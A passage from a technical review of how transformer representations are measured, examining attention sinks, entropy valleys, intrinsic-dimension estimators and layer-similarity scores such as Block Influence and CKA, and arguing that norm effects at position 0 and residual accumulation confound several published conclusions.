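An attention head's weights on earlier tokens add up to 1, so they cannot all be zero. Many heads put most of their weight on position 0, where the vector they copy is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues counted position 0 as a sink for a head if it received at least 30% of the head's attention on average. In the intact LLaMA3 8B, it was a sink for 85–100% of the heads in the layers concerned, and after the ablation it was a sink for none. The researchers propose that language models work in three phases: early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it while sinks limit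 further mixing, and the last layers refine the prediction.

Long vectors and sinks tend to occur together, but a model can have either without the other. Across the six models, changes in the norm at position 0 had a correlation of only 0.58 with changes in the number of sinks, and in some models sinks remained after an ablation had removed the valley. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues trained models with normalisation on both sides of each sublayer, which suppressed the massive activations but left the sinks in place. They could suppress either phenomenon alone without measurable harm to language modelling. The theorem gives no reason to expect a valley in a model with sinks but no long vector, unless its ordinary tokens actually become more alike.

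Models can also predict well without strong attention sinks or a clear entropy valley, whatever the valley does in an ordinary transformer. Su (2026), in *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, trained models with gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by learned values between 0 and 1. The gate can turn off a head's output without a sink. These models had much weaker sinks and no clear valley, and at about 450 million parameters their perplexity was 14.64, slightly better than the 14.79 of an ordinary transformer.

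The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. The long vector at position 0 exists, the model relies on it, and it lowers the entropy of the prompt's matrix. It doesn't follow that the middle layers compress the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that a few dominant directions preserve high-level context there while the model discards redundancies. But the dominant direction in their theorem is that of x₀, and massive activations have nearly the same values for every input, so this direction cannot hold the context of any particular prompt.

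Other conclusions from the curve need the same caution. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports that normalised entropy falls almost to zero in the middle of an ordinary model but not in one with narrower middle layers. It interprets this fall as a sign that the token vectors have collapsed into very few dimensions. Skean and colleagues found higher entropy in Qwen2.5-Math than in Qwen2.5 and inferred that training on reasoning helps a model retain context. A change in the norm at position 0 could produce either difference.

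However, as Skean and colleagues replaced more of a passage with repeated tokens, entropy in the middle layers of Pythia-410M fell sharply. The text therefore has some influence on the low entropy in those layers, though repetition might also create more long vectors.

### Bottlenecks in multiple-choice prompts

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) is the largest study of the valley so far. It covers 14 models from four families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, with 19,880 prompt-model combinations. Eliasof subtracts the mean of a prompt's token vectors, calculates e^H from what remains, and checks whether the minimum over the sampled depths lies inside the network rather than at the first or last layer.

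| Version of the measure | Prompts with a minimum inside the network |
|---|---|
| Centred vectors | 99.97% |
| Centred, then scaled to unit length | 91.3% |
| Raw vectors | 85.7% |

The second row does not supply the missing control, because all three versions include position 0, and centring before scaling lets it affect every other token. In the earlier prompt, where the first token has norm 100, the mean of the 101 vectors has a component of length 0.99 along x₀, so centring gives every ordinary token the same component in the opposite direction. After scaling, tokens that were orthogonal have a cosine of about 0.49 with one another. If the first token had norm 1,000, the cosine would be 0.99, and the prompt would again appear to fill a single direction. Scaling before centring would avoid this.

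The stability of the bottleneck also fits an origin at position 0. Its depth stayed the same when Eliasof reworded the instructions, reordered the answers or replaced them with placeholders, and it was the same in all five languages of one test. Eliasof treats this as evidence for a robust stage of processing, but one would also expect it from a vector that hardly depends on the text. The training results fit the same origin. The bottleneck was absent in an untrained Pythia-410M and appeared as the model learned, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that long vectors, sinks and the valley emerged together at around step 1,000 of 143,000.

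Eliasof's interventions give more information about the ordinary tokens. One used two prompts that differed in a single answer option and copied only that option's vectors from one prompt into the other at the bottleneck. The model then switched to the new option in 9.9% of cases. Copying in the vectors of an unrelated option raised the new option's score much less. The ordinary tokens therefore still carry specific information about their content where the prompt as a whole looks most compressed.

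In a second intervention, Eliasof kept only the strongest quarter of the directions at the bottleneck, and accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points. But random changes of the same size often lowered accuracy as much, so this result does not show that the dominant directions are especially important.

### Embedding tasks and the compressed layers

Much of the appeal of the bottleneck interpretation came from practical results. Developers often use a layer's activations as embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts for tasks such as search and classification. Skean and colleagues found that, on 32 such tasks, the best intermediate layer beat the last layer by 2–16% on average and was often near the middle of the model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the test on larger decoder-only models and found the best results at 25–75% of the depth. Next-token prediction, however, kept improving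 through the last layer.

They infer that embedding tasks benefit from compression. The overlap in depth between the compressed phase and the peak in embedding performance is weak evidence for this, because they place the compressed phase at 20–85% of the depth, a range wide enough to include any peak near the middle. The last layers may also do worse because they specialise in predicting the next token, which would favour earlier layers even if nothing were compressed.

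Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, where they tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two dedicated embedding models layer by layer. Performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity dipped or stagnated at around 40–60% of the depth, near the lowest entropy. It peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. They also tested whether a sentence's embedding was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The models made the most mistakes on this test in the same middle layers.

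Position 0 may also be partly responsible for this dip. For the general-purpose models, Rizwan and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens, including the first. If the first token's vector has norm 100 and the other 100 tokens have orthogonal vectors of norm 1, those 100 vectors add up to a vector of norm 10. Two unrelated sentences with the same first vector would then have a cosine of 0.99, and small differences would determine which sentences count as similar. When they used only the last token's vector in the paraphrase test, a plateau or a slow rise mostly replaced the dip, as this explanation would predict.

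It cannot be the whole explanation, though. Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recover each token's identity from its own vector, which involves no averaging over the prompt. Accuracy was lowest in the middle layers and partly recovered later. Ordinary tokens therefore do seem to change in the middle of these models, regardless of the entropy of the whole prompt. One of the embedding models, which lets tokens attend in both directions, had a similar stretch of low accuracy while its entropy stayed roughly constant.

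Two other papers choose layers outside the compressed region, which fits poorly with the idea that compression itself makes good embeddings. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends layer 10 of Evo, a model trained on DNA, just before the first token's norm surges and the spread collapses at layer 11. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) looks for layers with high entropy in the second half of the model. Entropy peaked there at around layer 27 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 28 in Qwen3-4B, well after the valley. It uses the activations to speed up text generation, so its choice of layer may not suit search or classification.

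## Case: the rise and fall of intrinsic dimension

In the middle layers of many language models, entropy falls but estimated intrinsic dimension, another common measure, rises to a peak. The two curves describe different sets of vectors. Skean and colleagues measured the spread of all the tokens in one prompt. Studies of intrinsic dimension usually take one vector per text, often that of the last token, and compare thousands of texts. When the last token is used, position 0 is absent from the data, so its extreme norm can't produce the curve directly.

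The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe them locally. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although each point on it has three coordinates in the room.

### The published curves

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, found that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls across the layers of convolutional image classifiers. In two families of networks, the estimate peaked at between 100 and 120, at 20–40% of the depth. In the last hidden layer it was about 12 to 25, and networks with lower values there made fewer errors.

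Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found a similar early peak in transformers trained on proteins and images. In the protein models, the estimated intrinsic dimension peaked at 20 to 32, depending on model size, then fell to between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers, and rose again at the end.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, extended the finding to five language models with 32 layers each, using the last token of 20-token texts. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT-6.7B it lasted from about layer 17 to 23. The peak was missing in untrained models and on shuffled text. Probes for syntax and meaning reached roughly their best accuracy within the peak, while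 information about sentence length declined. They concluded that the peak marks an abstraction phase in which the model first completes its linguistic analysis of the text.

Valeriani and colleagues had instead placed abstract content in the layers after the peak, where intrinsic dimension is low. Their methods were different, as they averaged over tokens and tested for content with nearest neighbours instead of trained probes. Still, the height of the curve alone is evidently not enough to locate abstract information in a model.

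### From two distances to a dimension

The most common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It assumes that the points have constant density out to the second neighbour. The first neighbour then lies at a random place inside a ball of radius r₂. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the chance that the first neighbour lies within r₂/μ of the centre is (1/μ)ᵈ. In other words:

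P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ⁻ᵈ

Taking logarithms gives −ln P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = d · ln μ. The analyst calculates the ratio for every point, plots the left side against ln μ and reads d from the slope. Maximum likelihood gives a formula for the same quantity:

d ≈ 1 / (average of ln(r₂/r₁))

The estimate is 5.5 if second neighbours are typically 20% farther away than first neighbours, and about 50 if they are only 2% farther away. A high estimate therefore means that a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far from it.

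The general maximum-likelihood estimator uses k neighbours of a point x:

d(x) = (k − 1) / Σ ln(rₖ/rᵢ), with i running from 1 to k − 1

This gives one estimate per point, and the analyst then has to average them. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) mentions both the arithmetic and the harmonic mean, which can differ widely. For local estimates of 5 and 50, the arithmetic mean is 27.5 and the harmonic mean is 9.1. A third estimator, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th, to reduce the influence of small-scale noise. Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE and looked for a neighbourhood size at which the estimate was stable.

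### Scale cancels, but stretching doesn't

Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same factor leaves these ratios unchanged, so uniform norm growth can't create the hump, and dividing each layer by its typical norm can't remove it. The hump's presence after that correction is therefore no evidence for the curve, because the correction doesn't change any curve computed from these ratios.

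Norms can also grow by different factors for different tokens, which does change the ratios. Valeriani and colleagues took their activations after the first normalisation step of each block, before averaging over tokens, and still found the hump, so uneven norms probably don't explain it in protein and image models. Cheng and colleagues, however, worked with the raw residual stream.

Unequal spread between directions is a more serious confound. Ansuini and colleagues showed this by adding a random amount of brightness to each image in a set of handwritten digits, the same amount for every pixel in the image. This stretched the data along one direction, and the estimated intrinsic dimension of the input fell from about 13 to 3. In a small network trained on the altered images, the estimate rose and then fell across the layers, but it did not do so in the same network trained on the original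 images.

In a limited sample, an image's nearest neighbours were now mostly images of similar brightness, so the ratios largely reflected a single coordinate, even though brightness can't have removed ten coordinates from the data. As *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out, multiplying one coordinate by a large factor reduces the measured dimension to one. An early layer that shrinks such a direction would raise the estimate again. Outlier dimensions could also lower the estimate in a transformer, so standardising each layer would be a more informative check than rescaling it.

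### A proof that the dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the rising part of the curve can't reflect a real increase in dimension. TwoNN, maximum likelihood and GRIDE all aim at the pointwise dimension, which describes how fast the probability in a ball around x shrinks with its radius r:

d(x) = limit of ln P(ball of radius r around x) / ln r, as r goes to 0

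On a flat sheet, the probability is proportional to r², so the pointwise dimension is 2.

The proof concerns Lipschitz maps, which never multiply a distance by more than some fixed number L. Linear maps, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual additions all meet this condition, and standard attention meets it if its inputs are bounded. Such a map f sends every point within ρ of x to a point within Lρ of f(x), so the ball of radius Lρ around f(x) holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius ρ around x. As ρ shrinks, ln L becomes negligible next to ln ρ, so the dimension at f(x) cannot exceed the dimension at x. The true dimension can therefore only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next.

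Schulte and Rügamer nevertheless found that the estimates rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, especially in the early layers. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through the models and applied GRIDE to the last tokens at six neighbourhood sizes.

Researchers already knew that these estimators give values that are too low in high dimensions. Ansuini and colleagues treated estimates above about 20 as lower bounds, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains that the necessary sample size grows exponentially with the dimension. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that the estimates fell drastically short as the dimension increased. Comparisons between layers would still be meaningful if this bias were consistent. Schulte and Rügamer's theorem is the stronger objection because it implies that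 the estimates move in the wrong direction.

### What moves the estimates

The number of coordinates per vector can't explain the rise and fall of intrinsic dimension, since it is 4,096 at every layer of all three models. Average cosine similarity can't explain it either, because it hardly changed before the last layer, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia. It would be a poor explanation even if it had changed, because it depends heavily on the shared mean, which cancels out of Euclidean distances, and it describes random pairs of texts, whereas the estimators use only close neighbours.

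Norms grew in step with neighbour distances, and Schulte and Rügamer regard this growth as the likely cause of the larger distances. It can't fully explain the hump, because multiplying all distances by a common factor leaves their ratios unchanged. In early layers, however, the distances to near and far neighbours increased by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards 1 and raises the estimate. Suppose a point has neighbours at distances 1 and 1.2, and a layer adds a new component to each text that raises every squared distance by 3. The distances become 2 and 2.11, and the estimate from this one ratio rises from 5.5 to 19. In later layers, the distances to far neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell.

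Schulte and Rügamer also calculated the entropy of the last-token vectors across prompts, after subtracting their mean. This entropy rose and fell much like the estimated dimension in the language models and in several image models. They suggest that both curves reflect how evenly the variance spreads over directions.

A model in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) helps explain the link. In a Gaussian cloud with variance vₖ along direction k, the squared distance between two random points is 2 Σ vₖZₖ², where the Zₖ are independent standard normal variables. With 100 equal variances, the standard deviation of this squared distance is 14% of its mean. If one direction holds half the total variance and the other 99 share the rest equally, the figure rises to 71%. Spreading the variance evenly makes distances more alike, which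 tends to raise the estimated dimension, even though the cloud has 100 dimensions in both cases. Nearest neighbours are not random pairs, so the link is only approximate.

The spread of variance probably doesn't fully explain the hump, either. Ansuini and colleagues generated Gaussian data with the same covariances as the last hidden layer of an image network. The estimated dimension was about 18 and stable for the real activations, but far higher for the Gaussian data, where it kept growing with sample size. So the real activations had structure that their covariances didn't describe. Running the same control at every layer of a language model would show how much of the hump comes from covariance.

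### Last tokens and the theorem

The theorem treats each layer as a map from one vector to the next. That fits a convolutional network, where the activations for an image depend only on its activations one layer earlier, but not the last token of a text, whose activations also depend on the tokens before it. For example, the last tokens of "She sat on the river bank" and "He robbed the old savings bank" have the same vector before the first layer. After attention they have different vectors, but a function of the last token's vector alone would give both the same output.

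The argument does hold for the vectors of all tokens taken together as one larger vector. The last token's vector is only one part of it, so its dimension can rise across layers, though never above that of the whole input. If each of 20 tokens varied independently along one coordinate, the dimension at the last position could go from 1 to 20 without violating the theorem. The same objection applies to the token averages of Valeriani and colleagues. Schulte and Rügamer propose that any sound estimator should give non-increasing values across layers, but this requirement is too strict for last tokens.

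They have a second result that avoids the problem. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many possible texts and countably many activations, and a countable set has dimension zero. Under a literal definition, then, the true dimension of a language model's activations is zero at every layer, whether or not the model is trained. An estimate of 30 is therefore not an estimate of the true dimension, and the true dimension can't be used to compare layers.

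Researchers are interested in the apparent dimension at the scale of the gaps between texts. A fine grid of dots on paper looks two-dimensional, although its dimension falls to zero as the scale shrinks to zero. At a finite scale, even a Lipschitz map can raise the apparent dimension. For example, a few hundred points scattered over a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide look like a line, but they look like a surface after a linear map squeezes the strip into a square.

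### The peak as a statistic of neighbour distances

If the curve summarises neighbour distances, its value depends on which neighbours the sample contains. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, tested this with sets of 10,000 texts that ended in between 1 and 10,000 different nouns. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, a text's closest neighbours nearly all ended in the same noun as the text itself. The estimator therefore measured how one word varies between contexts when there were few nouns, and how words differ from one another when there were many. For N texts and k neighbours, the switch begins at N/k nouns, or about 156 for k = 64. It occurred at the predicted point in seven other models.

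Changing the variety of words in a sample can reverse a comparison. Nouns had higher estimates than prepositions in samples with their natural variety of words, but lower ones when Osman and colleagues limited both classes to 25 words with 400 texts each. A second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers near the switch, and they identify it as an artefact. The peak in the middle layers was relatively stable on both sides of the switch and at all six neighbourhood sizes, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one choice of sample or scale.

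The estimates also depend on sentence structure. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, compared sentences that differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined their clauses. The nested "that" versions had higher estimates in all six models, and in most of them the gap began near the usual peak. Differences in vocabulary or length therefore can't explain the gap.

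Comparisons between whole curves are weaker evidence. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's estimated dimension and how well its activations predict human brain responses to language. Any two curves that peak in the middle layers will correlate, whatever the reason for each peak. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses the TwoNN curve to set each layer's capacity. This requires a useful ranking of layers but not a true count of coordinates.

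Intrinsic dimension can rank layers usefully without measuring how abstract their information is. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, probes for syntax and meaning generally stayed accurate after the estimated dimension had fallen, so a layer can hold abstract information without a high estimate. At most, the peak marks where that information first becomes easy to read.

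## Case: high similarity between neighbouring layers

Entropy and intrinsic dimension describe one layer at a time, while another common measure compares each layer's input with its output. In large language models the input and output are often nearly parallel, especially in late layers. Much of this similarity would appear even if every layer added something new, because each layer adds its update to a running sum, and an update of a given size turns the sum less as the sum gets longer. Several papers have nonetheless concluded from the similarity that late layers do little.

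### The argument for redundant layers

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream. They called the score Block Influence (BI):

BIₗ = 1 − average of cos(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) over tokens

A score near 0 means that the layer leaves the direction almost unchanged. Men and colleagues deleted the layers with the lowest scores. Llama 2 13B kept 92% of its average score on 13 benchmarks after they deleted a quarter of its layers.

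Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used the angle instead of the cosine and compared layers up to dozens of steps apart:

d(hₗ, hₗ₊ₙ) = arccos(cos(hₗ, hₗ₊ₙ)) / π

"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" measured the angular distance between the activations entering and leaving each block of n layers, at the last token of each text. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. The paper removed the block with the smallest distance and briefly retrained the shortened model to repair the damage. Llama 2 70B kept most of its MMLU accuracy until it had lost 40–50% of its layers, then dropped to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral 7B and 20% for the Qwen models of the time.

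A third argument is about the kind of change a layer makes. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) tested how well a single linear map predicts one layer's activations from those of the previous layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, decoder models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 scored around 0.99.

These numbers come from older models, but researchers have made the same argument about newer ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared the norm of the vector each layer adds to the residual stream with the norm of the stream before the addition. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio dropped sharply near the middle of the network and stayed low until the last few layers.

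### The cosine that addition alone produces

Suppose again that every layer adds an orthogonal vector of length 1, so that the stream has length √l after l writes. The next write is orthogonal to hₗ, so hₗ · hₗ₊₁ = ‖hₗ‖² = l, and

cos(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) = l / (√l · √(l + 1)) = √(l / (l + 1))

After 31 writes, the cosine between the 32nd layer's input and output is 0.984. This layer still adds as much as the first, in a direction no earlier layer used, but both redundancy scores rate it far lower than the first.

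| Writes already in the stream | Cosine | Block Influence | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 0.935 | 0.065 | 0.115 |
| 15 | 0.968 | 0.032 | 0.080 |
| 31 | 0.984 | 0.016 | 0.057 |
| 79 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

The same holds for blocks of layers, where the cosine is √(l / (l + n)). Eight layers turn the stream by 45 degrees if they start after 8 writes, but by only 30 degrees if they start after 24. A method that removes the block whose input and output are most similar would therefore always choose the deepest one. Gromov and colleagues found the smallest distances among deep blocks in most models, but the blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest. Accumulation can't explain that exception, so it is more informative than the general trend.

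In an appendix, Men and colleagues derive nearly the same formula for a model with random weights. They take it to mean that a deep layer's role "may be relatively small". However, they assume that a layer's output is about equally large at every depth, so the formula is just as consistent with deep layers contributing as much as any others to a residual stream whose norm has grown.

Trained models don't follow the formula exactly, because their writes are neither equally long nor orthogonal. If a write is orthogonal to the stream and r times as long, the cosine is

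cos(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) = 1 / √(1 + r²)

If writes lengthen at the same rate as the stream, r stays constant and so does the cosine. With orthogonal writes, the 4.5% growth per layer in GPT-2 XL would give a cosine of 0.957 at every depth. In Pythia-410m, where each middle layer turns the stream by about 26 degrees, the cosine is 0.90. Neighbouring layers are similar in both models, but neither model shows the steady rise in the table.

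Cosine similarity also misses some large changes. A layer that doubles the length of the residual stream vector without changing its direction has a Block Influence of 0. Because neither redundancy score subtracts a mean, a layer that changes (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1) also appears to do almost nothing, even though it has replaced everything specific to that token if the 10 is shared by all tokens.

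### Linear maps and relative lengths

The linearity score has a similar weakness, although Razzhigaev and colleagues centre the activations before they calculate it. Their score is the share of the variance in a layer's output that the best linear map from its input can explain. The residual connection carries the input into the output unchanged, and a linear map predicts that part perfectly. If the layer's own write is completely unpredictable and its spread is r times that of the stream, the score is

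1 / (1 + r²)

When r is 0.1, this is 0.99. A layer that computes nothing linear at all can therefore get a near-perfect score if its write is small relative to the stream. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted each layer's input from its output and scored only the difference, linearity fell considerably. They partly attributed the high scores to the small size of the writes.

One of their experiments is also evidence against assuming that similar layers do little. They trained small Mistral-style models with an extra penalty that pushed the cosine between neighbouring layers towards 1. The layers became less linear, and the 650-million-parameter model's average score on the SuperGLUE language benchmark rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They suggest that the model compensates for the smaller changes between layers with more non-linear processing. The training texts were mostly simple stories and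 textbooks, so the gain may not carry over to large models.

The relative lengths in Llama 3.1 70B are harder to dismiss. With equal orthogonal writes, the relative length is 1/√l, which falls only from 0.18 after 30 writes to 0.14 after 50, much too gradually to produce a sharp drop. Csordás and colleagues also found that the direction of the writes changed at the same depth. The writes pointed partly against the stream through most of the first half, which suggests that layers were removing information, and partly along it in the second half. Late layers in this model therefore behave differently, although the main measurements come from only ten maths problems. Writes along the stream also turn it less than orthogonal writes of the same length would, which pushes the cosine closer to 1.

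### CKA and a few dominant inputs

CKA avoids some of these problems. Take the same n inputs at two layers, put their activations in the rows of matrices X and Y, and subtract each column's mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. As Kornblith and colleagues show, the numerator equals a sum over all pairs of inputs a and b:

‖YᵀX‖² = Σ (xₐ · x_b)(yₐ · y_b)

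CKA is therefore high if the pairs of inputs with large dot products at one layer also have large dot products at the other. Growth in the typical norm does not affect it, but differences in norm between inputs affect it greatly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs have activations of norm 100 that all point the same way, and the rest have norm 1. Before centring, the 100 ordered pairs of those ten inputs contribute 10¹⁰ to the sum, while the 980,100 ordered pairs of the other inputs contribute at most about 10⁶. Two layers could have unrelated arrangements of the other 990 inputs and still have a CKA above 0.999.

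A very similar effect occurred in image classifiers. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) plotted the CKA between every two layers of residual convolutional networks. In networks that were large relative to their training data, the plots contained a bright square, where a long run of layers all had high CKA with one another. In these layers, the first principal component explained most of the variance and was nearly the same from layer to layer. Removing this component almost erased the square.

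In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), the same researchers traced that component to a small group of images. Most images had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. The activation vectors of those few were also unusually long. In one network, these images had blue backgrounds, while in an identical network trained from a different random start, they had white ones. When the researchers left out the 10% of images with the largest values, the square disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough.

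After this removal, the first component explained much less of the variance and the long run of near-identical layers was gone. The original plots had therefore shown how the layers treated a few plain backgrounds rather than images in general. Many of these layers did still contribute little to the networks' accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found that linear probes improved very little from layer to layer inside the square, and that deleting blocks of layers from the middle stage hardly changed accuracy. So the probes and deletions were enough to show redundancy without the CKA plot.

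### Effective depth

Gahtan and colleagues apply CKA to language models and, unlike the earlier papers, compare the result with what accumulation alone would produce. They average each text's token vectors at each layer and calculate the CKA between all pairs of layers. With ρ(k) for the average CKA of layers k steps apart, the effective depth of a model with L layers is

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) · ρ(k)), with k running from 1 to L − 1

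D equals 1 divided by the average entry of the full L × L table of CKA values. It is 1 if all layers arrange the texts identically, and L if no two layers have anything in common.

For the reference value, suppose that all writes have the same covariance matrix C and are uncorrelated with one another. After i writes, the stream has covariance iC. Its covariance with the stream after j writes, for a larger j, is also iC, because the two share only the first i writes. So

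CKA(hᵢ, hⱼ) = ‖iC‖² / (‖iC‖ · ‖jC‖) = i/j

If the layers' writes are equally large and completely unrelated, averaging over all pairs of layers gives an effective depth of 2L / (L + 1), which is below 2 for any number of layers L. For a 32-layer model, it is 1.94. Someone unaware of this baseline might conclude that such a model wastes 30 of its layers.

Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 models on 10,000 web texts each, and 15 were below the reference. The gap was 32–44% in the Qwen3.5 models, about 40% in OLMo-2, 23–28% in Pythia, 24% in Llama-3.1-8B and 21% in Mistral-7B. The other model, Gemma-3-12b, was 17.6% above the reference.

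They then repeated the measurement with four corrections. The table shows how far each model was below the reference, in per cent, so a negative number means the model was above it.

| Model | Average of all tokens | Second token only | Tokens scaled to unit length | Top component removed | Top three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | −17.6 | 41.6 | 34.4 | 31.4 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.1 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 38.6 | 35.1 |
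| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.8 | 16.4 | 44.3 | 38.4 | 35.2 |
| Pythia-70M | 28.2 | −6.5 | 30.1 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

All 16 models were below the reference after scaling every token to unit length, and also after removing the top component. The general finding therefore holds after these corrections, but comparisons between models do not. Without correction, Gemma-3-12b's layers appear unusually varied and Llama-3.1-8B's moderately similar, but the two models are only seven points apart after scaling to unit length.

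Position 0 probably causes the shifts in both models, since its vector is far longer than the others in each. Centring doesn't fully remove its effect when activations are averaged over each text, even though the vector hardly varies between texts. Averaging over T tokens scales the vector's contribution by 1/T, so the average varies with the text's length. In layers where position 0 dominates, differences between texts would then partly reflect length, whereas in other layers they would reflect content.

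The correction in the second column is less useful than it sounds because it replaces the whole average with the value at one token, rather than just dropping position 0. That token has only one token of context before it, which may be why the correction moves Qwen3.5-27B so far in the other direction and puts Pythia-70M above the reference. Averaging over every position except the first would be a cleaner test.

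### What explains the gap

Gahtan and colleagues conclude that correlated writes account for most of the gap. The original reference assumed equal, unrelated writes, so they recalculated it using measured values. Using each layer's measured write size did not close the gap in any model, with or without the initial embedding, and all 16 stayed 17–77% below the new reference. When they also included the measured similarity between writes, all 16 were 3–89% above the updated reference. Correlation between writes is therefore more than enough to explain the gap, and the real streams are more varied than this simple calculation predicts.

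The size of the gap also depends on the original reference's assumption that all writes have the same covariance, and so vary along the same directions. If each layer instead writes into its own directions, equal and uncorrelated writes give a CKA of √(i/j) rather than i/j, and a 32-layer model has an effective depth of about 1.46. This is 25% below the reference and almost exactly the uncorrected value for Llama-3.1-8B. A gap of 20–25% is therefore weak evidence that writes are correlated. The gaps of around 40% in OLMo-2 and most Qwen3.5 models are too large to explain this way.

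Direct measurements of the writes also support the conclusion. Gahtan and colleagues report that the writes of neighbouring layers have an average CKA of 0.60 to 0.85 in six of the models, whereas unrelated writes would score close to 0.

Writes can be correlated even when training has not produced redundant layers. With random weights, the Llama-3.1-8B architecture has an effective depth of about 1.11, 43% below the reference, and OLMo-2-7B has nearly the same effective depth before and after training. A plausible reason is that even a random layer gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so its write partly repeats the arrangement of texts already in the stream.

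An experiment by Gahtan and colleagues suggests that the similarity is hard to avoid. They multiplied the residual stream of a 12-layer model by a constant before every addition, which weakens what earlier layers added. A constant of 0.75 left the effective depth about the same. Constants of 0.5 and 0.25 raised it, but the model then learned little beyond how often each character occurs. The experiment used a single small model trained on Shakespeare, so other designs might combine varied layers with good predictions.

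### What removing a layer shows

Deleting layers tests what a model can do without them, which similarity between activations does not measure. The results depend heavily on the choice of test. When Men and colleagues removed 27% of the layers from a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, its MMLU score stayed at 43%, but its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8. In the uncompressed version, the score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Choosing among four answers evidently requires much less of the model than writing a summary.

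Gromov and colleagues saw the same split in Llama 2 70B. Its accuracy on grade-school maths problems and common-sense sentence completion fell as soon as they removed any layers, but its accuracy on MMLU held up, even when the model had to write out its reasoning first. They suggest that early layers matter most for stored knowledge and late layers for reasoning.

A simpler method ignores similarity and removes the deepest layers first, sparing only the last one. Without retraining, this did much worse than removing the most similar block, but after retraining, the two methods were nearly equal. The similarity scores therefore help to find layers that a model can lose without retraining, but they add little to the simpler method if the model is retrained.

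Block Influence works reasonably well for ranking layers for immediate deletion. Gahtan and colleagues skipped layers of Llama-3.1-8B in order of their Block Influence scores. Skipping two layers raised perplexity from 4.6 to 5.8, and skipping eight raised it to 56.1. When they instead ranked layers by their effect on effective depth, skipping two raised perplexity to 662. But even with Block Influence, none of the eight models they tested could lose more than two layers before perplexity rose by over 10%, so few layers are dispensable by that stricter standard, however similar their inputs and outputs are.

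Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and separately measured two effects that deletion normally mixes, the change in the later layers' writes and the change in the final prediction. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later writes, but it changed the prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Late layers therefore seem to work fairly independently of one another while still contributing to the output. The small effect on later writes is partly expected from geometry, because skipping a short write barely changes the direction of the stream that later layers read. But the final prediction is computed from the same stream and still changed, so a small change in direction can matter.

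A further test skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Layers in the second half then had much less influence on both writes and predictions, which suggests that these layers mostly refine the prediction at their own position. This claim is more specific than saying that late layers do little, and it doesn't depend on how parallel a layer's input and output are.

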